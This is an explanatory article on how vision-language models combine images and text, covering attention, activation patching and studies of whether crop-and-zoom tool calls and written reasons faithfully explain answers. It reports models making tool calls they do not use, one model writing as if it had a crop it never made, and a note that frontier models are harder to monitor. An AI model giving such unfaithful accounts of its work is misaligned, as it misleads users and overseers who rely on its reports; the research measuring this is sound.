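# How vision-language models combine image and text: attention, circuits and the faithfulness of explanations

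## How a joint vision-language model turns an image and a question into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and read receipts or street signs. In a joint vision-language model, the image and text enter one network together, and its internal layers combine them to produce an answer, often a single word with no working shown. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to explain this process. They have also had to decide what makes an explanation correct, since a wrong one can look just as convincing as a right one.

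Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, gave a model a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" To answer, the model must in some form find the panel that holds the star and retrieve the letter from that panel. The output is just a letter, so it shows neither step.

Their model was Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemma 3 4B, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is easier to follow step by step, because its sizes are public and fairly small, and because *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) maps parts of its internals. It has 4.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The latest version of *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Interpretability experiments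 mostly use models nearer Gemma's size, and the largest that Gandikota and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters.

### From pixels to image tokens

The example image is a square canvas with four panels side by side, holding a circle, a star, a heart and a square, with the letter T inside the star. Gemma 3 works on square pictures of 896 × 896 pixels and resizes anything else to fit. Its vision encoder, a 417-million-parameter network called SigLIP, processes the picture first. The encoder divides the picture into 4,096 patches (64 rows of 64), each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. It also combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch on the star's edge can already reflect that the edge belongs to a star. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder was trained with a variant of the CLIP objective,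 which rewards a network for matching pictures to their captions, and then tuned on visual assistant tasks. The developers kept its weights frozen while the language model learned to use its output.

Gemma 3 averages each block of 4 × 4 neighbouring patch vectors into one, because passing all 4,096 through the rest of the model would be slow. This leaves a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. An adapter, here a single linear projection, turns each of these into an image token, a vector of 2,560 numbers, which is the length that the language model uses for a piece of text. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) gives these sizes in a study of how many image tokens a model can discard. Each token stands for a square 56 pixels wide, so a panel a quarter as wide as the canvas corresponds to 16 image tokens, and the letter to a few of those.

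The question goes through a simpler process. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a 2,560-number vector for each. These text tokens follow the image tokens in one sequence. Gemma's chat format then adds markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the final token in the sequence. That token starts out with no information about stars or letters, so all of it has to come from earlier positions.

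### Inside the decoder

The sequence now enters the decoder, a stack of 34 layers that also does the work of an ordinary language model. Each position carries a running vector through the stack, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update at position *i* and layer *ℓ* as

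$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the output of attention and *f* the output of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The formula omits some normalisation steps that keep the numbers in range. Because the layers only add, the vector at the top of the stack is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove or replace one of them and let the rest of the network run as before. Most experiments on internal computation rest on that.

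Attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. It consists of separate units called attention heads, eight to a layer in Gemma 3 4B and 272 in all. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the receiving position with the keys at the positions it may read from, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies across. In symbols, for receiving position *i* and source position *j*,

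$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, 256 in Gemma, so the head divides each score by 16. The mask *M* is 0 where position *i* may read from position *j* and minus infinity where it may not. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the matrix *W_O* converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If one image token scores 4 and the other 255 score 0, it gets about 18 per cent of the weight; if it scores 8, it gets about 92 per cent.

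The architecture therefore allows a head to match a query at the text token "star" against keys at the image tokens of the second panel, and to copy information about that panel into the text token. Experiments are needed to show whether any head does this.

In a language model, a position normally reads only from itself and earlier positions. Gemma 3's attention mask also lets all 256 image tokens read from one another, but they still can't read from a question that comes later. The residual streams at the image tokens are therefore identical whether the user asks about the star or the heart, and everything specific to the question has to happen later in the sequence. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model in which attention is unrestricted across the picture and prompt, so the image tokens can change with the question. Most of Gemma 3's layers also stop a text token from reading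 more than 1,024 positions back, but one picture and a short question are too short to reach that limit.

The MLP works on one position at a time. In the simple form that Zhang and colleagues give,

$$f_i^{\ell} = W_U\,\sigma\big(W_B\,(a_i^{\ell} + h_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

the matrix *W_B* expands the vector, in Gemma's case from 2,560 numbers to 10,240, the nonlinear function *σ* damps some of them, and *W_U* brings the result back to 2,560. (Gemma's own version has an extra gating step.) Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, treat each of the intermediate values, together with the weights leading into and out of it, as one neuron. An MLP cannot fetch the letter from the picture. It can only transform what is already at its own position, for instance by turning a representation of a letter's shape into support for the matching word.

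After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of the 262,208 vocabulary entries. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities. If T has the highest probability, the model prints T. For a longer answer, it appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process. The scores are computed only from the final token's residual stream, so at some point in the 34 layers attention must have moved the letter's identity there from a few image tokens. The information may have moved directly or through the question's text tokens, and experimenters have disagreed about which.

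### Where image and text meet

Gemma's layout is one of several. "Cross-modal attention" is attention from text positions to image positions or the reverse, and the term refers to different things in different designs.

Flamingo, a DeepMind model, keeps the image separate from the text sequence and feeds it in through added cross-attention layers. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) froze a trained language model and inserted these layers between the existing ones. Their queries come from the text, while their keys and values come from visual features that a separate module has condensed to 64 visual tokens. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(*α*), with *α* starting at 0, so at the beginning of training the combined model behaves exactly like the original language model. Visual information enters the text side only through the new layers, so a researcher can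 list the layers that perform cross-modal attention and switch them off. BLIP, a 2022 model from Salesforce, also has cross-attention layers in its text decoder, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision in the same group.

LLaVA, the Qwen-VL line and Gemma 3 place the image tokens in the same sequence as the text, an arrangement that Nikankin and colleagues call an "adapter" architecture. No layer is reserved for vision. Cross-modal attention is the part of ordinary attention in which the query comes from a text token and the key from an image token, and one head can read from both kinds of token in the same pass. Studying it therefore requires separating it from the other attention weights by token position. The image tokens also have their own residual streams, which change from layer to layer, so the same image patch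 has different representations at layers 5 and 25. *FusionAudit* (2026) describes a variant called DeepStack, in which the model adds visual features again at several layers. An experiment on such a model that altered the image tokens only before the first layer would leave these later additions intact.

Vision-language models with the same design can differ in when they began learning from pictures. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call it late fusion when developers add pictures to a language model already trained on text, and early fusion, or native multimodal pre-training, when they mix pictures and text from the first step. They found that, with the same total data, early fusion preserves text performance better, while late fusion does better on image captions, though its advantage shrinks as models grow. Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL both use the adapter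 design, but Nikankin and colleagues point out that Gemma's decoder learned from pictures throughout its pre-training, while Qwen2-VL's began as a text-only model.

Native models also differ in how they take in images. Chameleon and Emu3, two of the models in *The Narrow Gate* (2024), convert images into discrete codes from a fixed vocabulary, much as a tokenizer does with text, and can generate both images and text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder and projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the decoder, with their coordinates added. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) uses small decoders of the same type, with 32 × 32 patches. Encoders are still common. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), Moonshot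 trained Kimi K3's vision encoder from scratch by next-token prediction, whereas the Youtu model combines a ready-made encoder with mixed training throughout.

Cross-modal attention means the same thing in all of these native models as in LLaVA, but the models differ in how much visual processing is left to the decoder. In Gemma 3, the encoder may already have recognised the star before the decoder receives the image tokens. An encoder-free decoder receives little more than pixels, so recognising the star becomes another step inside the decoder that researchers have to explain.

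### What an explanation is about, and when it is faithful

Suppose two systems both answer the star question with T. The first can call a cropping tool. It requests the region between 224 and 448 pixels from the left edge, an outside program returns an enlarged crop of that region, and the system then writes its answer. A log keeps the request (the tool call) and the returned crop (the observation). The second system is Gemma 3 as described above, which answers in one pass through 34 layers and leaves no record except the answer.

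The first system's log provides a ready-made explanation, which is that the system cropped the star's panel and read the letter. The log shows that the call took place with those coordinates, but researchers have to test separately whether the answer depended on the crop, because the original picture was also in the input. The log also doesn't show how the system chose the coordinates or read the T, since both happened inside a network much like the second system's. The second system has no such log, so researchers have to find the intermediate steps among 272 attention heads and 348,160 MLP neurons before they can test whether those steps matter.

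Gemma 3 has an optional procedure called Pan & Scan that splits large or elongated images into several crops, because small text can become unreadable at the encoder's fixed resolution. A fixed algorithm chooses the crops before the model runs, so this cropping is not a tool call.

An explanation target is the thing an explanation is about. It can be a tool call or a reason that the model writes, either afterwards when a user asks for it or before answering, as Gemma 4 does in its thinking mode. It can also be something inside the model, such as an attention pattern over the picture, a circuit (a small set of components that together carry out a task), or a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity that researchers extract and try to label, perhaps as "star shape"). Statements about a tool call and about a circuit can both be correct for the same answer, but evidence for one is not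 evidence for the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. "The model found the star and read the letter inside it" is highly plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had picked the most prominent letter in the picture and that letter happened to be the T.

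Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because a person who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with explanations than without doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do well with it because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

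The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes a doctor who accepts a decision-support system's reasons without checking them, and argues that research on language models has put too much weight on plausibility.

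Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the full computation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Systems claimed to be interpretable by design still need testing. They had attention mechanisms in mind, but the same applies to a log of tool calls.

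### Changing the network to test an explanation

Researchers change something inside the network and see how the answer changes, because looking at an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful. Often they also need a counterfactual input, which matches the original except in one respect and has a different correct answer. For the star question, this could be the same strip with a K in the star instead of the T. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) kept the question fixed and changed the picture. With photographs, they could do this by mirroring the scene, so that "left" became "right". They used only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly.

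Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from reading from others. The experimenter chooses the receiving positions, the source positions and the layers, then sets the matching entries of the mask *M* to minus infinity. Softmax gives those connections zero weight and redistributes the weight among the remaining positions. For example, one could block the final token from reading any of the 256 image tokens at any layer, and see whether the model still answers T or how far the probability of T falls. A large fall suggests that the model needed the connection. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the model may not have been using the connection, or the information may have taken another path once this one was blocked. Salazar and colleagues say that knockout tests necessity, meaning whether the model can do the task without the connection, not whether it normally uses it.

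Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another, and so gets closer to the question of use. The experimenter runs the counterfactual strip, with K in the star, and stores the activations. Then comes a run on the original strip, in which the stored activations overwrite the model's own at a chosen layer and chosen positions, and the remaining layers proceed as usual. If the answer switches from T to K, the copied activations carried the letter and later layers made use of it. Salazar and colleagues measure the switch with a restoration score. With a subscript on each probability for the run it comes from, the score is

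$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde y) - P_{x}(\tilde y)}{P_{\tilde x}(\tilde y) - P_{x}(\tilde y)}$$

where *x* is the original input, *x̃* the counterfactual and *ỹ* the counterfactual's answer. If K has a probability of 0.02 on the original strip, 0.92 on the counterfactual and 0.47 after the patch, the score is 0.5. The patch can cover the residual streams of all the image tokens at once or be as narrow as the queries of a single head.

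The choice of inputs determines what a patch can reveal. When K replaces T in the same panel, the star is in the same place in both runs, so a patch that carried only the star's location would not change the answer. Gandikota and colleagues therefore varied both the picture and the question, and arranged the letters so that each kind of information would produce a different answer. If the patch carries a finished answer, the model prints the letter from the other run, but if it carries only a location, the model prints the letter at that location in its own picture.

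Some experimenters use noise instead of a counterfactual. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* adds random noise to all the image tokens until accuracy drops to chance. It then restores one component at a time to its original value and measures how much of the logit difference (the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's) is recovered. This avoids having to build matched pictures, but noise is unlike the model's usual input. Salazar and colleagues caution that corrupted pictures may activate mechanisms that intact pictures do not.

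## Tool calls as explanations, and whether the model uses what they return

How much a log of tool calls explains depends on how the system gets from the last logged step to the answer. In some older systems, the output of the last step is the answer, so these systems are the easiest to judge.

### Programs whose output is the answer

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) gave a question and some example programs to GPT-3, a language model that could not see the picture. GPT-3 wrote a new program in which each line called one of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping routine or a small question-answering model. An interpreter ran the lines in order and stored each result for later lines to use. To answer whether a truck was to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program would locate the people, crop the area to one side of them, check that area for a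 truck and return "left" or "right". The system then joined each line's inputs and outputs into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to write ordinary Python instead. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph could have in a fair split, the generated code counted eight muffins and two children, divided, and returned 4. For the star question, a program of this kind would find the star, cut out that patch and pass it to a module to identify the letter, so the module would never receive the other three panels.

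Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the steps, because the interpreter computes the answer only from the recorded values. If the detector had found six muffins, the answer would have been 3. But the guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside each module. The module that would read the letter is BLIP-2, another vision-language network, so a single line of code hides the process that needs explaining. For questions about video, ViperGPT passes a description of the scene and a list of possible answers to GPT-3, which could choose the most likely answer regardless of the description, and the record would not show whether it had.

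Surís and colleagues tested which modules mattered by replacing a module's output with an uninformative default and measuring how far performance fell. For example, they could have the object detector return the whole picture every time. Researchers now run a similar test on models that crop pictures while they reason.

### Three paths from picture to answer

*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thinking about images, where a model encodes a picture once and then reasons in text, from thinking with images, where it produces or requests new images as it reasons. The most common form of thinking with images is crop-and-zoom, which the cropping system in the star example used. Each crop adds image tokens to the sequence, and the model may then crop again or answer. OpenAI's o3 made the method prominent in 2025, and smaller open models such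 as DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 followed.

Su and colleagues describe the code that some of these models write as a "transparent, verifiable record" of the model's thought process. But the code is a weaker record than ViperGPT's, because the network that answers still has the original picture and can answer without using the crop.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, draw the possibilities as a causal graph. Its variables are the image *I*, the question *Q*, the tool call *T*, the returned observation *O* and the answer *Y*. Influence can reach the answer in three ways:

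- On the direct path, (*I*, *Q*) → *Y*, the model reads the letter from the original strip.
- On the observation path, *T* → *O* → *Y*, the call selects a region and the crop of that region informs the answer.
- On the shortcut, *T* → *Y*, making the call changes the answer whatever comes back. A model that has just asked to zoom in on the second panel may become more confident in a guess it had already made.

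Only the observation path makes "it cropped the star's panel and read the letter" a faithful explanation.

### Taking the tool away, then corrupting what it returns

Wang and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions about fine detail. Their first intervention compared each model with itself, once with its cropping tool and once with a prompt that offered no tools. The second let the model call the tool as usual but returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the picture, every time. These are the results on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs:

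| Model | Accuracy without tools (%) | With tools (%) | With random crops (%) | Usual calls per question | Random-crop runs that hit the call limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 50.3 |
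| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

DeepEyes made about one call per question but gained nothing from it. Its score rose by 0.5 points, or one question out of 191, when every crop was wrong. Results were similar on the other four benchmarks, where no score changed by more than 1.6 points. In one run with random noise in place of the crop, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. It wrote that the glove had a smooth and pliable texture, and answered "rubber". Thyme's scores also barely changed, but it called the tool on only about one question in ten, so this is weak evidence about whether it uses its crops.

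Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points from its tool but lost 64.2 points when the crops were random. It often detected that a crop did not match its request and tried again, and 84.8 per cent of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls. Runs that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test and made the models answer at the limit. Accuracy recovered to 73.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B but only to 36.6 per cent for Mini-o3.

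Both figures are still well below the same models' scores with no tool. The random crops must therefore have not only withheld evidence but also led the models away from answers they could have reached from the original picture. Mini-o3's 64.2-point loss shows that what the tool returns strongly affects it, but not that good crops raise its score by 64.2 points. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better with plain black images, scoring 61.8 per cent even without forced answers. In one such run it attributed the black image to a technical fault and went back to the original photograph.

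### Visual Evidence Gain

The third intervention changes one crop and leaves everything before it alone, so the model cannot go off on a different search. Wang and colleagues stop the run at a chosen point, add the marker that opens an answer, and read the model's probabilities for the answer options. From these they compute a gap,

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

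which runs from −1 to 1. They take it before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop returned for the same call. Visual Evidence Gain is the improvement with the real crop minus the improvement with the random one:

$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{random}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{random}}$$

Suppose the star question is multiple choice. Before cropping, the model gives T a probability of 0.50 and K, the strongest wrong option, 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, a gap of 0.85. After a random crop, they are 0.65 and 0.25, a gap of 0.40. The real crop widened the gap by 0.65 and the random crop by 0.20, so the Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.45. Both versions contain the same call, so the subtraction cancels any effect of making the call itself. Wang and colleagues average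 over three random crops.

On V\*, DeepEyes' gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, a difference of only 0.053. For 81 per cent of DeepEyes' calls, the gain was within 0.01 of zero. Without the random-crop comparison, the calls would have looked very useful.

Qwen3-VL-8B gained an average of 0.198 per call. In 64 per cent of its calls, the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the crop arrived, which left almost no room for gain. The remaining calls averaged a gain of 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, its mean gain was −0.20, so the crops in those runs did affect the model, but for the worse. Mini-o3's average gain fell from 0.104 for the first call in a run to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls.

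### Four kinds of run

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort whole runs into four types by a fixed rule. A run with no calls is "no-call". A run is "calling without looking" if the gap exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a gain of at least 0.01. Of the rest, runs that kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95, or that used up all their calls, are "looking without planning". The remaining runs are "calibrated".

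| Model | No-call (%) | Calling without looking (%) | Looking without planning (%) | Calibrated (%) | Total gain from tools (points) | Part from calibrated runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

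Most of the benefit on V\* comes from the calibrated runs, which are a minority for every model. This is partly due to the definitions, since a run counts as calibrated only if a crop raised the standing of the correct answer, so these runs are bound to include many that the tool helped. The share of runs in each group is more informative and has some independent support. Across three of the models, the final answer was already settled in the text before the first crop in about 58 per cent of the runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28 per cent of the calibrated runs.

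### Questions that don't need a crop

A model may not use its crops because it can answer the question correctly without them. In *R^2*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly on seven benchmarks, with and without tools. Tools clearly helped on at most 12.44 per cent of the questions in any benchmark. The model reliably solved more than 60 per cent of the questions in V\* and HR-Bench, another high-resolution set, whether or not it had tools.

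For *VisualNeedle* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues wrote 300 questions about details too small to make out in the full picture. They also tested much larger models than Wang and colleagues had, and replaced the crops returned by the tool with black images. On V\*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4 per cent with real crops and 84.3 with black images. On the new questions, its score fell from 56 per cent with real crops to 12 with black images, slightly below the 16.3 it scored with no tool. A model that can answer most questions without its crops on one benchmark may depend on them almost completely on another, so any claim about whether a model uses its tool needs to specify the task.

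Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, removed the crops from training as well. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use. In both training and testing, one copy received real crops and the other received a short text notice that the image had been skipped. They scored 78.5 and 78.0 per cent respectively on V\*. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a call is its text, which names a target and gives its coordinates. If so, a call may still be useful when the model takes the shortcut in the causal graph, because writing down where the star is could help it read the original picture. The explanation "it located the star" might then be faithful even where "it read the enlarged crop" is not. But the V\* results give little evidence that the text helps, because the original model scored 80.6 per cent by answering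 directly, higher than either fine-tuned copy.

### A relevant crop and a used crop

Checking whether a crop shows the right thing is much easier than intervening on it. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the question and a crop, and asked whether the crop contained the object the question was about. They counted a run as faithful if at least one of its crops passed this check. Among runs that answered correctly on V\*, 57 per cent of DeepEyes' and 43 per cent of Pixel Reasoner's counted as faithful.

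The judge doesn't see how the model reached its answer, so this test measures whether the crops are relevant rather than whether the model used them. Relevance and use can differ greatly, as in DeepEyes, where more than half of the correct answers came with a crop of the right object, yet Wang and colleagues could replace all the crops without lowering the model's score. A model can also use an irrelevant crop, for example by cropping the wrong panel and reporting the letter there. A low score is still a useful warning, because if no crop shows the star, the log cannot support the claim that the model read the letter from a crop.

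In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure use in two ways. Decision value is the probability of the correct option after the real crop minus its probability if the model must answer before the call. Evidence value is the probability after the real crop minus the average after random crops, which is similar to Visual Evidence Gain. In the star example, the probability of T was 0.50 before the call, 0.90 with the real crop and 0.65 with a random one, so the decision value is 0.40 and the evidence value is 0.25.

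A call with a positive decision value but no evidence value is "performative", because a random crop would have helped as much. A call with a positive evidence value but no decision value is "unnecessary", because the crop was informative but the model could already answer. Peng and colleagues classify a call as spurious unless both values exceed a small threshold. By that standard, 87.4 per cent of DeepEyes' calls and 40.7 per cent of Mini-o3's calls on V\* were spurious.

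Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the decision value depends on forcing an answer just when the model had chosen to crop, and that the model may then be less able than usual to answer. This could also explain part of DeepEyes's large improvement after random crops. Comparing two crops returned for the same call avoids the problem.

Hou and colleagues used a judge of this kind to reward relevant crops during training. Peng and colleagues audited that reward and another in which the model judges its own crops, using runs from a partly trained model. On V\*, only 21.0 per cent of the tool calls credited by the first reward and 14.7 per cent of those credited by the second were both needed and used.

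### Training models to use their crops

Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is the cause, because a reward for correct answers is the same whether or not the crop contributed. Testing this hypothesis requires training runs that differ only in the reward. Peng and colleagues trained two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with a reward for correct answers alone and the other with an extra reward for calls that passed both of their tests and a penalty for all other calls. Spurious calls on V\* fell to 82.1 per cent in the first copy, which reached 80.1 per cent accuracy, and to 31.4 per cent in the second, which reached 89.5 per cent.

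The starting model's rate was already 88.2 per cent, so reinforcement learning did not create the problem, at least here. Rewarding only the model's answers did little to fix it.

A model trained to pass two tests will do well on them, so Peng and colleagues also stopped runs at the first crop and compared the answers given with the real crop and with a random one. For the model with the added rewards, accuracy was 11.0 points higher with the real crop. For the model rewarded only for answers, the difference was under two points. Crop-and-zoom models can evidently learn to depend on what they fetch, which makes their logs better explanations even though the log format is the same.

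Zhao and colleagues measure dependence without using the correct answer. They take the text the model wrote after a crop and compare its probability given the real crop with its probability given random ones. This can detect a model that used a crop to reach a wrong answer. It could also give a high score to a model that described the crop carefully and then based its answer on something else, because it tests whether the text depends on the crop but not whether the answer does.

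### What the log settles

Because a log reliably records whether a tool call took place, it can correct a false impression. Hou and colleagues found that Thyme ran a visual tool in fewer than 10 per cent of its runs, and that it often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had never made one. A reader can see this immediately from the log, but not from the model's written account.

Testing whether a tool call mattered requires an intervention. Visible steps make this easier because the observation is a separate image that passes between two programs, so an experimenter can swap it without access to the network's internals, as Chen and colleagues did with commercial models. Measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires more access because it uses the model's probabilities.

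Random and black crops test what happens when the evidence is missing. Returning a crop in which a K replaces the T would test more specifically whether the answer follows the letter in the crop. If the model then answered K, that would strongly support the log's account of where the letter came from.

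## The model's own written reasons, checked against its behaviour

A model that answers without tools leaves no log, but a user can ask it for its reasons. After answering T to the star question, Gemma 3 might write that it found the star in the second panel and read the letter inside. This post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have caused the answer and can at best describe what did. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning first. It can then attend to that text as it answers, so the reasoning may affect the answer. Neither kind of explanation covers steps that the model never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

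### Reasons that fit the picture

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people who must judge a model's answer without seeing the picture, as blind users often do. In one example, a model wrongly gave the time of day in a photograph as noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows from a high sun. To catch such errors, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn each explanation into yes-or-no questions and check them against the picture. A second score measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. When participants saw the product of the two scores, they were 11.1 points more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones.

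These scores compare the explanation with the picture and the answer options, but they don't test what the model used to reach its answer. An explanation can become more accurate about the picture while the model's decision depends less on the picture's details. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports this pattern in the average results of four small models. After training on written rationales, the score for how well their reasons matched the image rose from 61.5 to 79.3 per cent, while the score for how much their decisions responded to changes in the relevant visual evidence fell from 75.1 to 65.7 per cent.

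### Editing the cited detail

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats a model's explanation as a hypothesis and tests it by editing the image. The test uses 120 image-question pairs from OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge as well as the image. The vision-language model answers each question and explains its answer by naming the most important visual feature. A language model then extracts that feature from the explanation and writes instructions for an image editor to change it. If the model cited a stethoscope as its reason for answering "doctor", the editor might replace the stethoscope with red headphones.

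The model then answers and explains again. A judge gives a prediction score *PCS* of 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and an explanation score *NCC* of 1 if the new explanation reflects it. Otherwise each score is 0. For each cited concept *i*, the Counterfactual Consistency Score is

$$\text{CCS}_i = \text{PCS}_i \cdot \text{NCC}_i$$

so both must be right. The average ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both written the edits and judged the results. When Qwen3-235B took over both jobs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, about what InternVL3-14B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had scored in the original set-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over those two models is therefore no larger than the effect of this change.

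A low score can also understate how faithful an explanation is. If the man with the stethoscope is wearing a white coat, "doctor" may still be a reasonable answer after the edit. High scores can mislead too. Suppose the model explains its answer to the star question by citing the T inside the star, and the editor changes that T to a K. A model that simply reads the most prominent letter would also switch its answer to K if the letter inside the star was the most prominent. Moving the star to another panel would distinguish the two explanations.

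### Removing and restoring a whole input

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld an entire input, so they needed neither an image editor nor a judge. They gave each of ten models one of two inputs and asked it to answer, to predict its answer if it had both inputs, and to say whether the first input was sufficient. Then they ran the model with both inputs. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

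| Task | Two inputs | Predicted changes of answer (median %) | Actual changes (median %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (mm-IMDb) | Plot summary; poster | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Function parity (IsoBench) | The same function as text; as a picture | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Maximum flow (IsoBench) | The same network as text; as a picture | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Driving questions (GoldenView) | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8 | 28.7 |

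Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and starting input. In the other two, no answers changed. The film figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change, but a looser criterion still gives 62.9 per cent.

Naming a future answer is a difficult test of self-knowledge. A model might predict that the poster will change its answer but not what the new answer will be, and its current answer could still be its best single guess. The models also did badly on the question about sufficiency, which doesn't have this problem. On the film task, they labelled their input insufficient in a median of 11.6 per cent of cases. These labels were usually right, but they covered only 13.9 per cent of the inputs for which the answer later changed.

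Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. On the film task, the models' replies implied in 48.8 per cent of cases that the text alone would have produced the same answer and the image alone would not. Running the models on each input separately confirmed this pattern in 25.5 per cent.

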